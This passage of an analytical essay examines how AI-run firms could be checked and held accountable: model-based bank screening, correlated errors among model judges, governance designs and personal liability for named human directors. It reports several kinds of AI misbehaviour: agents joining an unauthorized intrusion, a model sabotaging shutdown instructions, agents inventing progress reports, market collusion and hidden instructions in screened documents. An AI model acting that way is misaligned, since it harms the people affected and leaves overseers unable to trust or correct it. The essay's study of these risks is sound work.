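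Applicants can already automate much of the work of applying for bank accounts. Meow's customers can have an agent form a company and apply for an account in one conversation. If agents start sending banks hundreds of applications at a time, employees who read each one will fall behind, and banks will have another reason to automate their reviews.

Norm Ai, which leads the partnership behind Delaware's AIC framework, sells software that checks companies' work against laws and regulations. Its founder, Nay, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, describe lawmaking as a way to turn human goals into "legible directives". They invite companies that build AI agents to help develop the framework.

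Norm Ai is therefore helping to shape rules that its customers may later pay it to help them follow. Its expertise is useful to the state, because officials can enforce a rule more easily if software can check compliance. But the company also has a reason to prefer rules that software can check over rules that need human judgment, such as a requirement that directors understand the business. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez don't propose that AICs buy Norm Ai's software or that the state use it. If an AIC and the state both used it, a misreading of the law could go undetected, because the state's software would approve the same unlawful conduct that the AIC's software had allowed.

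People would still decide which companies enter Delaware's sandbox, so officials are more likely to automate the later work of reading the records.

### Do models prefer what models write?

A model that screened applications from AI-run firms would mostly read text written by models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour such text. They collected 109 product advertisements, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, all human-written, and had five language models write their own versions. GPT-4 first reduced each advertisement to a list of facts, so that the human and model versions would describe the same product.

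Each model then chose between a human version and a model's version of every item, and saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the model's version.

| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
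|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The difference was largest for product descriptions, which are probably the closest of the three to a firm's description of itself. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. Only six people judged each kind of item, and the models are now old.

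None of the texts was labeled, and Yu (2025) suggests in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models may not have been recognizing an AI author. The cause affects whether this should be called discrimination, but it makes little difference to a firm, because a model-written application would have the advantage either way.

A firm might also be able to send the same well-written application to every bank, even if the banks use different models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices that Laurito and colleagues had recorded. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general appeal of each writer and the habits of each judge would predict, a difference Żatuchin could not distinguish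 from zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points.

An experiment with job applications points the other way. Models tended to choose résumés they had written over those written by people or other models. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Simple changes to the screening reduced this bias by more than half. If banks' models had the same bias, a firm would benefit from finding out which model its bank used.

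Żatuchin also found that, where the records allowed a check, a model typically decided about 40 percent of items by the texts' position rather than their content, choosing the same position, first or second, even when the texts were swapped.

No one in these experiments asked a model to approve a bank account. A compliance check has written criteria, which may leave less room for a preference in style. But if the preference carried over, a shopkeeper who wrote her own application could do worse than an AI-run firm with nobody in charge. Being unconventional would then hurt the firm less than the theory predicts, and might even help it.

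### Three checkers or one?

A bank might try to protect itself by checking applicants with several models. Suppose three models each miss 10 percent of bad applicants, and a bad applicant gets in only if all three miss it. If the models' mistakes are independent, 0.1 percent of bad applicants get in (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three make exactly the same mistakes, 10 percent get in, the same as with one model.

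Today's leading models fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The models come from three companies, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

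The table applies that correlation to the three checkers. For simplicity, it treats them as a single checker 56 percent of the time and as independent the rest of the time. It also assumes that each checker wrongly flags 5 percent of good applicants, and that the bank rejects any application with at least one flag.

| Checkers' mistakes | Bad applicants accepted, per 1,000 | Good applicants rejected, per 1,000 |
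|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 143 |
| Correlated at 0.56 | 56 | 91 |
| Identical | 100 | 50 |

Independent checkers catch far more bad applicants than correlated ones, though they also turn away more good ones. A bank that wrongly assumed its checkers were independent would expect to accept one in every 1,000 bad applicants but would actually accept 56.

A common formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

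*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For the three leading models, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. The test deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. People's mistakes evidently overlap too, but less, since Kohli's figures for human annotators were equivalent to between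 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of items.

The overlap also doesn't disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

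Shared errors can also shut out good applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3 percent if each employer had picked at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job. But if banks used similar models, an honest firm that one bank wrongly rejected might have trouble finding another that would accept it, whereas cannabis companies survived because a few banks judged them differently from the rest.

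A firm can also search for these mistakes deliberately. Suppose a bank's model would wrongly accept one in 200 versions of a bad application. An agent with access to a similar model could test 1,000 versions in private and have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If other banks' models had the same weakness, that version would work on them too.

AI agents have already broken into a company's systems to get information about the system evaluating them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations joined an unauthorized intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

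### The case for automated checks

Human checkers have set a low standard. *Global Shell Games* found that nearly half of the company sellers who replied to its inquiries offered a company without asking for proper identification, and auditors in Gujarat hid about two-thirds of the violations. A model could do better even if it made mistakes that other models also made.

Automated checks would also be cheaper. In the earlier example of a bank looking for firms with nobody behind them, investigations at $200 each cost about $1,440 per firm caught. If software could investigate for $2, the bank would spend about $14 per firm caught, and checking small customers would make commercial sense. Software could also check continuously. An employee may look at a company when it opens an account and then not again for years, while software can examine every payment and detect when the owner stops approving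 them.

A model is harder to bribe, too. Gujarat's auditors wanted next year's contract from the factories they inspected, but a model has no income to protect. But somebody chooses the model and writes its instructions, and one bribe to that person could let in every dishonest applicant. The company that sells the model may also want to keep its customers happy. Applicants might be able to influence the model through the documents it reads, for example by hiding instructions in them. Törnberg warns of a similar risk when AI agents review papers.

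Cheap checks may also have the same weaknesses as expensive ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models used as judges with models built specifically for judging. The specialized models were cheaper and faster, but their errors correlated with the language models' errors. The comparison covers only two specialized models, so others may differ.

People would still write the criteria that automated regulators and banks apply, which is a good reason to doubt step 3 of the argument. For example, a legislature could require every firm to name a person who can stop any payment within an hour. A model that tested this every month would push firms toward human control more consistently than a busy bank officer does. Automation would then increase the pressure on firms to keep forms that people can understand.

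This works best when the criterion is a fact that software can test. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, built a simulated mining settlement in which a central ledger compared every attempted action with the recorded state of the world. The researchers gave some inhabitants false information, and the ledger refused all 5,455 invalid actions that those inhabitants attempted. When a language model took over the inhabitants' decisions, none of its 2,581 claims of finished work was false, so the ledger had no false claims to reject. The researchers did not test a capable agent that was trying to get around the ledger.

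Banks have no ledger that shows who really controls a company. If a bank or regulator uses an AI model to apply a vague criterion like "adequate human oversight", a developer's update to the model could change what the criterion means in practice, even if nobody edits the rule.

People could still catch this drift without reading every file. A bank could have its employees investigate 200 randomly chosen firms that its model had accepted. If 5 percent of accepted firms had nobody in charge, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If only 1 percent did, the chance of including at least one would still be 87 percent. Banks could therefore avoid making the choice described in step 5. But a bank saves money by dropping the investigations, and employees who rarely do them may lose the skill, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

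### Two designs for governing AI agents

*Institutional AI* proposes to control agents with external rules and penalties, set out in what it calls a governance graph. The graph lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the events that change its standing. One program monitors the agents' actions and messages, another imposes the penalties, and a permanent log records every step. A human regulator could inspect the rules and the log without understanding how the agents work internally.

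The design relies on penalties that exceed what an agent gains by breaking a rule. As with faked paperwork, the penalties must be larger if the monitor misses some violations. A monitor that shared the agents' blind spots could miss the same kind of violation every time, and then no fine would deter violations of that kind.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in simulated markets, where AI agents selling goods can profit by dividing the market among themselves instead of competing. The agents colluded less when the rules were enforced during trading than when there were no rules or when they were only instructed not to collude. This supports using penalties as well as written policies. But the test covered only market behaviour, so it doesn't show whether such a system could recognize a company with nobody in charge. Training new models on the behaviour of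 well-governed groups of agents is still only a proposal.

Törnberg pays more attention to the judges in his design, arguing that agreement among agents may be weak evidence if they share a model or training data. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's opinion before it sees the others. He also recommends allowing independent appeals and making an identifiable person or organization accountable for each agent. In banking, this could let a rejected firm appeal to a checker built on another model.

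Using a model from a different supplier may not make that appeal very independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's models. Adding five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. An appeal to a person, or a check against payroll records, might add more than another model would.

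Törnberg has not yet tested his seven principles. He runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that applies five of them, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results. He proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules, to see what each rule changes. He writes that such experiments could show whether agents keep to the objectives people set, but not whether those objectives are legitimate. People would still have to decide whether a bank's model should require a named human.

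## Would requiring an accountable human keep AI-run businesses in check?

Since automated checks can drift, lawmakers might instead require every AI-run firm to have a person whose money or freedom is at stake. Personal liability has made some managers more careful, but courts and regulators seldom enforce it, and an owner can pay someone else to take on the liability. Requiring an accountable human would probably restrain AI-run firms only if that person could stop the firm, knew enough to judge when to stop it, and was responsible for few other firms.

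### A company with no human members

American law may let a company do without people altogether. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps that would leave software in control of an LLC:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
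3. The founder transfers the software and its equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, but nobody inside it could overrule the software. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer, because a company that never answers a lawsuit can lose it by default.

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, considers companies without human controllers dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime, because they would be harder to catch than people and "impossible to punish". Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, are more hopeful, arguing that giving an AI a legal form could reduce bad behaviour because legal action would then have a target. In an article that EastMojo republished, they add that most businesses require their partners to carry liability insurance,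 so an AI that had to stay insured would have a reason to learn and obey the law.

Bayern's four steps might not work for long. Matt Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left, partly because some statutes define an LLC as an organization of one or more persons. Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override the sections on when a company ends. New York's law, for instance, gives an LLC 180 days without members but lets the operating agreement set a different period. The uniform act that several states have adopted is stricter and dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, according to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026).

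Bayern also describes ways to make sure an LLC has members. Two LLCs could own each other. Or a founder could pay 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, and require 990 of them to agree to any change. The strangers would be real people with real passports, but they would have almost no chance of stopping the software.

Other countries leave less room for companies without an accountable human. Bayern, Burri and colleagues explain in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that every British company needs at least one human director. A British limited liability partnership could have two companies as its members, but if both left, a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. Under the prevailing view of German law, a company without members can exist only until someone dissolves it. A Swiss foundation must have human trustees.

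Few owners have a reason to set up a memberless LLC, since a bank would still ask it for a controlling person, and an owner who remains a member on paper avoids that problem. Bayern points out that a promoter could simply give a false name. It matters more whether being named makes a person watch what the firm does.

### What the named person could lose

Existing laws hold individuals responsible for businesses in several ways.

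| Rule | Who answers | What that person risks |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-person director (UK Companies Act 2006) | At least one director of every company | Damages for breach of duty, and a ban on being a director for up to 15 years |
| Certified accounts (US Sarbanes-Oxley Act 2002) | The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine for willfully certifying a false report |
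| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US) | A manager with the power to prevent or correct a violation | Conviction without having known of the violation, with up to a year in prison for a first food or drug offence |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | A named manager for each main area of a financial firm | A fine or a ban from the industry for failing to take reasonable steps |
| Unlimited liability | Partners or a sole owner | Their savings and property |

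People can also acquire unlimited liability without choosing it. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, a classification that removes limited liability.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine looks well suited to AI-run firms because prosecutors don't have to prove what the manager knew. The president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees was convicted and fined $250 because rats had contaminated food in a Baltimore warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), even though he had delegated sanitation to others.

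But the doctrine excuses a manager who was powerless to prevent the violation. A director who could not stop the firm's agents might therefore escape conviction, which would give an owner who wanted to protect a figurehead director a reason to keep that person powerless. To avoid this, the law would have to require the director to have the power to intervene, and punish the lack of it.

### Does personal liability change what managers do?

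Some of the best evidence on whether personal liability restrains bankers comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws on married couples' property protected part of a household's wealth from a husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Bankers who married later therefore had less to lose if their banks failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. Later-married bankers may have differed in other ways, such as age, but differences in liability that come from wedding dates are much less suspect than differences the bankers chose themselves.

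The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives certify their companies' accounts, had a mixed effect on conduct. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the law passed, American companies relied less on accounting adjustments to flatter their profits but more on business decisions that had the same effect, such as cutting research or discounting products to bring sales forward. The law also tightened audits, so the change can't be credited to the executives' signatures alone. An AI-run firm's director might similarly control whatever could lead to prosecution and neglect everything else.

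Managers rarely pay the penalties that the table describes. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything from their own pockets. Insurers or the companies normally paid. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged with certifying false accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

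However, two executives of an Iowa egg producer were each sentenced to three months in prison after a 2010 salmonella outbreak, under the same doctrine that was applied to the supermarket president.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime has produced few public fines since it began in 2016. In one case, in 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before the bank moved its customers to a new computer platform. Many customers were locked out of their accounts after the move. The regulator had to show only that he had not taken reasonable steps, not that he had written faulty code. A similar standard could apply to someone who supervises AI agents.

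About 95 percent of firms told the same regulator in a survey that the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to give a regulator that answer. But the regime may still work without many fines if having their names on a document leads managers to keep better records and ask more questions.

### When a firm can do more damage than it can pay for

Making the company pay for harm, without holding any person accountable, often isn't enough to deter it. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, as Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

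Suppose Anna's invoicing firm has $0.5 million, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that its agents will corrupt customers' accounts and cause $10 million of harm. Precautions costing $50,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, preventing an average of $150,000 of harm a year. But the firm can lose only what it has, so the precautions would save it an average of only $7,500 a year (1.5 percent of $0.5 million). If it cares only about its own money, it won't take them.

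In general, if precautions cost *b* and reduce the yearly chance of harm by *d*, a firm with assets *A*, less than the possible harm, will take them when

*b* < *dA*

The table compares ways to increase what the firm has at stake. The precautions cost $50,000 in every row.

| What is at stake | Yearly saving from precautions | Does the firm take them? |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million in assets | $7,500 | No |
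| The same assets, plus a business worth $2 million that would close | $37,500 | No |
| $4 million in required capital | $60,000 | Yes |
| Insurance for the full $10 million, with a premium that reflects the risk | $150,000 | Yes |

A firm needs more than about $3.3 million in capital before the precautions are worth their cost to it, which would exclude most small firms. Insurance requires less money up front. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs, would be $200,000 without the precautions and $50,000 with them. A firm that can't afford either the capital or the insurance probably shouldn't be doing something so risky.

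Insurance works this way only if the insurer can tell whether the firm takes precautions. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the firm again saves nothing by being careful. The cover also has to be large enough. If the policy paid out at most $1 million, taking precautions would lower the premium by only $15,000. Fasken reports that critics of Delaware's AIC ask whether the state should require insurance or a parent company's guarantee.

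A personal penalty could motivate precautions where a financial one can't. If Anna would give up $4 million to avoid prison, and punishment always followed an accident, avoiding prison alone would make the precautions worth $60,000 a year to her. If punishment followed only one accident in ten, that value would fall to $6,000. A long sentence that courts rarely impose may therefore deter an owner less than a modest penalty that she expects to face.

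### Prison or bankruptcy?

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued about this question in the Financial Times. Milei had announced plans for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents, and Harari replied four days later, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026).

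La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa de crear empresas* (2026) reports Harari's argument that prison is the greatest deterrent to human executives but is irrelevant to an AI. Human chief executives care about their companies but even more about their own freedom, he argues, whereas an AI chief executive would care only about the company. Bankruptcy would amount to ceasing to exist for the AI, so it would presumably do anything to avoid it.

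In his official reply, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), Milei promises that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers do wrong. Courts could dissolve them or seize their assets. He argues that if bankruptcy is like death to an AI, the AI has more at stake than a human executive who risks prison, so it should take fewer risks. He also thinks victims are better off with a company whose assets they can claim than with no protection.

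A healthy firm that wants to survive has good reason to avoid a crime that could lead to its dissolution. But suppose a firm will fail on Friday unless it finds $100,000, and it can raise the money only by fraud, with a 10 percent chance of being caught. An agent concerned only with the firm's survival would commit the fraud, because it gives the firm a 90 percent chance of surviving. A human director might refuse, because a director who lets the company fail can still stay out of prison.

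Milei's point about assets holds only when a company has enough of them. Even if Anna's firm were perfectly rational and strongly averse to dissolution, spending $50,000 on precautions would save it only $37,500. An owner who can set up a replacement company overnight has even less to fear from dissolution.

Penalties also may not deter an AI agent. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer, argues in Mint that fines deter companies because the people who own them or work for them feel the loss. He mentions a 2025 study in which an OpenAI model sabotaged instructions to shut down in 79 of 100 trials, but he attributes this to its training and doubts that a legislator could rely on it. *How to Count AIs* argues instead that taking away an AI's money and computing power would deter it whether or not it feels anything, because it needs them to pursue almost any goal. This seems plausible for an agent that pursues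 a stable goal over months, but an agent that starts each task with new instructions may have no such goal to protect.

Matthan cites the British East India Company as evidence that only personal accountability restrains a company. Parliament questioned Robert Clive about his fortune and later tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for seven years. But Hastings was acquitted, and the government eventually had to take away the company's powers. The case supports Milei's confidence in penalties against companies at least as well as it supports Matthan's argument.

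*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that giving AI legal personality could let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that responsibility for ordinary corporations ultimately remains tied to identifiable humans. Argentina's bill would keep that tie by requiring even its most autonomous kind of company to have a promoter with unlimited liability for obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

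### People who sign for a living

A nominee director lends a company their name and does what its real controllers want, or does nothing. The practice dates back at least to the 1990s, when the roughly 600 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held an estimated 15,000 directorships between them. British courts later disqualified some of the busiest nominees, including one who had been a director of more than 1,000 companies.

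Suppose a nominee charges AI-run firms $50 a month each and signs for 200 of them, earning $120,000 a year. If each firm has a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, the nominee can expect four accidents a year. If being punished would be as bad for the nominee as losing $500,000, the job is worth taking as long as fewer than 6 percent of accidents lead to punishment. Courts seldom punish directors, so the actual share is probably well below that.

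Prosecuting nominees more often would raise the price they charge, but some people would still take the job. A person with no savings can't pay damages, and a person who is desperate for money may give little weight to the risk of prison. So the law also has to reach whoever hired the nominee, which is difficult if that person isn't named in the records.

### Taking the blame for a machine

An honest director can fail too, because nobody can properly review 10,000 decisions a day. If something went wrong, the records would still show that a human had been in charge.

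*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the accountable human's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, which relied on her to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly all the driving.

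If AI-run firms treated directors in this way, owners could buy cheap agents, skip the safeguards and let an employee take the blame. A fairer rule would hold directors responsible for what they can control, such as spending limits, reliable records and a working way to stop the agents, rather than for every decision the agents make. Owners who denied them these tools would be responsible for the result.

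Even then, the rule would not cover every harm. *How to Count AIs* points out that capable agents may sometimes pursue their goals in harmful ways without telling any human. A director who had taken every reasonable step to prevent such harm would not deserve punishment for it, so victims would still depend on the firm's assets or its insurer for compensation.

### Can a firm leave the country?

A country that requires an accountable human may lose companies to one that doesn't. Gervais and Nay expect an AI-operated LLC could trade across the United States even if only one state allowed such LLCs, just as an AIC formed in Delaware could sell in Ohio. LoPucki thinks it is "virtually impossible for any government" to regulate algorithmic control, because companies can move easily and states compete for their fees.

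He may be too pessimistic, because a government can apply the rule to firms when they do business instead of when they are formed. It could forbid banks and payment providers from serving any firm without a verified accountable human, wherever the firm was registered. European privacy law already requires many foreign companies that serve Europeans to appoint a representative in the European Union. A firm that sold downloads for digital tokens could still ignore such a rule, but one that needed ordinary bank accounts, offices or large corporate customers would find that harder.

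### Giving the accountable human real control

The accountable person needs a way to stop the firm that doesn't depend on the AI agents' cooperation. A bank could provide one by freezing outgoing payments whenever that person asked. *How to Count AIs* proposes that every legally valid action by an AI-run company carry a digital certificate, which could serve the same purpose if the accountable person could suspend it. The owner should not be able to restart the firm by firing that person, so the bank could hold new payments after a dismissal until it had verified a successor.

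The director needs information to know when to stop the firm, and agents that invent progress reports, as HurumoAI's did, are a poor source. Instead, the director could get a short weekly statement from the bank and the payment provider showing refunds, disputed charges and unusual transfers. The director could also examine a random sample of the firm's decisions, since reading a few dozen carefully would reveal more than approving thousands automatically.

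The director also needs time. If one person could answer for at most ten firms, a 40-hour week would leave at least four hours for each. A director who earned $60,000 a year from ten firms would cost each one $6,000, a tenth of the revenue of the software seller with 100 subscribers described earlier. That is a heavy cost for a tiny business, so a government might exempt firms that can do little harm. Britain's personal codes for directors would make the ten-firm limit easy to check within the country, but a nominee could sign for ten firms in each of several countries unless their registrars compared records.

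Banks and registrars would have to check more than a passport, since many company sellers don't ask for even that. A bank could run the surprise test suggested for auditors, in which the named director has to stop a payment. It could then close the account of any firm whose director kept failing. Two tests a year at $20 each would cost far less than a detailed investigation of every customer.

A director who passed every such test still could not pay for $10 million of harm. The rule would therefore also have to require insurance, with cover that rises with the damage the firm's agents could do.
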